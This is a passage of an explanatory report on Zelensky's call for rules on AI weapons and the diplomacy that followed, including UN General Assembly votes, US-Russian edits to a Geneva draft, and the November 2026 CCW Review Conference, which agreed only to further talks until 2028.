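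Rules could instead cover how armies use the weapons, for example by requiring a person to approve every attack on people. Investigators could look into suspicious strikes afterwards, as they do with other war crimes. This would be much weaker than nuclear inspection, which aims to detect a weapons programme before anyone has a weapon. It might still discourage armies from breaking the rules if they care about their reputation or want to keep their allies.

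The nuclear system is itself in trouble. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed outcome. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, described the treaty as a bargain in which other states give up nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. It is hard to see an equivalent bargain for drones, because there is no small group of owners that could offer concessions to everyone else.

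### Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine tests AI-guided drones and offers its weapons for export, which makes it an awkward advocate for limits on AI weapons. KSL listed both the call to stop an arms race and the plan to export arms among the speech's three main points. *The Frankenstein War*, written the week after the speech, celebrates Ukrainians for having reinvented war through technology but also says that Zelensky's warning about the result "must be heeded".

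Zelensky said Ukraine "had no choice" but to build its long-range drones. If Ukraine alone gave up autonomous weapons, Russia would gain an advantage. A common rule would restrain both armies, so a government can consistently support such a rule and still build the weapons until it exists. The same reasoning led Zelensky to sign a decree in June 2025 to withdraw Ukraine from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia has never joined. Ukraine's experience with the Budapest Memorandum also helps explain its reluctance to disarm first.

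This reply is a good argument for developing weapons but a weaker one for selling them. Exports can pay for Ukraine's defence and give other governments a stake in its survival, but each sale also gives another army a better starting point, and not every buyer will be under attack. Ukraine could reduce this tension by writing limits on autonomous use into its export contracts, though it would struggle to enforce them for the same reason inspectors would.

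The reply also assumes that a common rule would bind Russia. If neither side could check the other's software, Ukraine would have to trust a government it accuses of breaking earlier promises, and would have a strong incentive to keep an autonomous mode ready in case Russia cheated. Russia could reason the same way about Ukraine.

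## How did governments respond, and did global rules follow?

Governments do not appear to have responded to Zelensky's remarks about AI, and by early December 2026 no global rules on AI weapons had followed. A large majority of states supported further work on such rules, but the United States and Russia opposed it. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, states could have opened treaty negotiations but agreed only to keep talking until 2028.

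### Replies to the speech

Russia, the United States, China and European governments said a lot about the war that week, but none of them seems to have taken up Zelensky's call for rules on AI weapons. The call was so brief and general that they had little to accept or reject. Even *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' account of a UN vote six weeks later, does not mention him.

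Most of the diplomacy that followed was already scheduled when Zelensky spoke. The General Assembly had passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and an expert group in Geneva was due to finish its work in 2026. Later action in those forums is therefore poor evidence that the speech changed any government's policy.

The Security Council also debated AI on the day of the speech, in a meeting that South Korea had arranged as that month's president of the Council. Guterres called for a legally binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. His proposal was far more specific than Zelensky's request.

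Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was talking about AI in general, and banning one kind of weapon would not require central control of it. Still, his statement made American support for a ban look unlikely.

### The General Assembly votes

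No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. On 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), with 15 abstentions. The resolution created a new UN forum to discuss these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In May 2025, 96 states attended the resulting consultations.

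The General Assembly voted again on 1 December 2025, about ten weeks after Zelensky's speech, and adopted a new resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Israel, Burundi and the United States joined the three earlier opponents, and China abstained again. The American switch is striking because the new resolution was modest. It encouraged states to hold further exchanges without setting up any, and called on the parties to the Geneva talks to finish drafting elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating at once.

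Ukraine abstained in 2024, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The record doesn't include their reasons, but countries that feel threatened by Russia may have been wary of limits on weapons they might need.

Ukraine very probably voted for the resolution in 2025. It was not listed as opposing or abstaining, and although 16 member states had no recorded vote, Ukraine did vote on two resolutions about outer space at the same meeting.

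That would be a shift toward the position in Zelensky's speech, but the speech may not be the reason for it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania also stopped abstaining, and only Poland did not. The new resolution was also easier to support because it no longer created a forum outside Geneva. Ukraine was not among the 31 sponsors that Stop Killer Robots listed in November, although sponsorship would have been an easy way to follow up on the call for rules.

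The Assembly adopted two broader resolutions on military AI the same day. One, on AI in the military domain, passed 167 to 5 and arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. The other, which demanded human control over the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, passed 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it. Three of them, the United States, Britain and France, had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes do not mean they want machines to make those decisions. The United States and Russia had already opposed both resolutions in committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

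### How one country can stop the Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and many favour an agreement that would prohibit some of them and regulate the rest.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal by formally objecting, even if the other 127 support it. This rule applies to opening negotiations, adopting the agenda, agreeing on a final text and deciding whether it will be binding.

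A country can stay free of a new protocol by declining to join it, without using this veto. Blocking the protocol also stops other countries from making a rule within the CCW, and so avoids the pressure that such a rule would put on countries that hadn't joined. Supporters of consensus can answer that a rule on autonomous weapons is worth little without the main military powers, which keep taking part because nobody can outvote them. Consensus has worked before, in 1995, when the parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely.

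By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. From 31 August to 4 September 2026, the group held its last meeting before the Review Conference. American and Russian diplomats spent roughly 15 hours cutting the draft behind closed doors, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), an article summarizing a Washington Post investigation. They reportedly removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a clause obliging users to consider ethics, and a provision that people must verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

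The Post relied on three sources and on documents it had seen. The US State Department and Russia's foreign ministry did not respond to its questions. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the result could mean that machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. The draft had no legal force, so the cuts did not legalise anything. Existing law already obliges attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military but, unlike the deleted provision, it does not clearly say that a person must do the checking. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which investigators believe had no link to an operator, could not have complied with that provision. Ukraine's own trials in Crimea might also have conflicted with it.

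The US military's own use of AI may also help explain the deletion. The Post reported that US forces used an AI chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 90 seconds. Enough people could check targets at that rate, but a legal duty to check each one would slow an army down or require more staff.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

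The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year. On the opening day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on limits.

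Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Russia had signalled this dispute at a preparatory meeting, where its representative complained that observers used the talks for "politicized" accusations against member states, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026). Russia let observers attend that meeting because it was technical, but said that this set no precedent.

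The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A clear majority of states instead backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority then gave up one element after another.

| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce |
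|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate by 2028 | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, with neither its content nor its legal force settled |

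By Thursday the delegates were also arguing about the purpose of an agreement. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary", which was close to the American and Russian position that existing law is enough. On Friday few people seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached.

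The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Overnight, treaty supporters offered to accept an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the majority had given up the word "protocol" with no chance of getting "negotiate" in return.

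Like Russia, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico. France suggested a "hybrid document", and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted stronger rules but softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia decided the final wording, but given this wider resistance, a binding protocol would probably have failed even if Russia had not objected.

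Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described it as a softened agreement to extend discussions for two years. An expert group is to report back in 2028. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called the deal an "empty agreement".

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the next expert group is supposed to produce an instrument, while the previous group was developing elements for one. The word "elaborate" in the new mandate does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used the same word in 2019 when it set up talks on a cybercrime convention, which Russia had promoted, and it adopted the treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, whereas the Geneva mandate leaves the legal form open,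 and Russia or the United States can block a binding instrument in 2028.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty say that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records Russia's argument that year that these rules need no adaptation. Russia also said that autonomous weapons can be more effective than human operators, reduce errors, and help in defence and against terrorists. It opposed both a treaty and a pause in development.

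The strike in Zaporizhzhia partly supports this view. Attacking the petrol station was already unlawful unless it was supplying the army, and a new treaty would not have changed that. But the strike does not support Russia's claim about errors, and neither army has published error rates that would allow a comparison.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants binding rules before the technology outpaces diplomacy. He would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Such specific bans could make a weapon unlawful before it hurts anyone. Under the general rules, investigators usually have to judge each attack after it happens, and may struggle to say who is responsible if nobody chose the exact target. The ban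 on blinding lasers is a useful precedent because states adopted it even though general rules against needless suffering already existed.

The existing rules also govern how armies fight, but barely address how many autonomous weapons states build or who else obtains them. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly expressed concern about an "emerging arms race" and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, both of which Zelensky had warned about. A treaty might not help much more with either problem, because it would be hard to check the weapons' software.

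Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, puts the number opposed at about a dozen. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons are among those a treaty would most need to cover.

### Ukraine's position and the routes outside Geneva

Zelensky's call did not turn Ukraine into a visible leader of the campaign for a treaty. At a CCW meeting in November 2025, seven weeks after the speech, Ukraine and 40 other states submitted a paper condemning Russia's invasion (United Nations, 2025). A year later, the diplomats who spoke to Politico did not name Ukraine among the countries resisting binding rules, and Stanciuc's examples of countries that want such rules do not include it either. This evidence is thin, and it is consistent with Ukraine either quietly supporting a treaty or preferring not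 to commit itself.

Supporters of a treaty can now pursue one outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told states in August that they would have another procedural option if consensus failed. After the conference, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. Willing states could negotiate on their own, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote.

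The Assembly took that second route for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 95 states had signed it and 74 had become parties, but no nuclear-armed state had joined. States with autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty on them. The treaty might still make the weapons less acceptable and discourage companies from selling them. But Ukraine, which had already decided to leave the mine treaty, would have little reason to accept limits that Russia had refused.

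The Assembly does not appear to have opened negotiations of its own in the two weeks after the Geneva conference. Its disarmament committee usually finishes its yearly session in early November, and the conference began after that, so the committee's next regular chance to respond is in autumn 2027.
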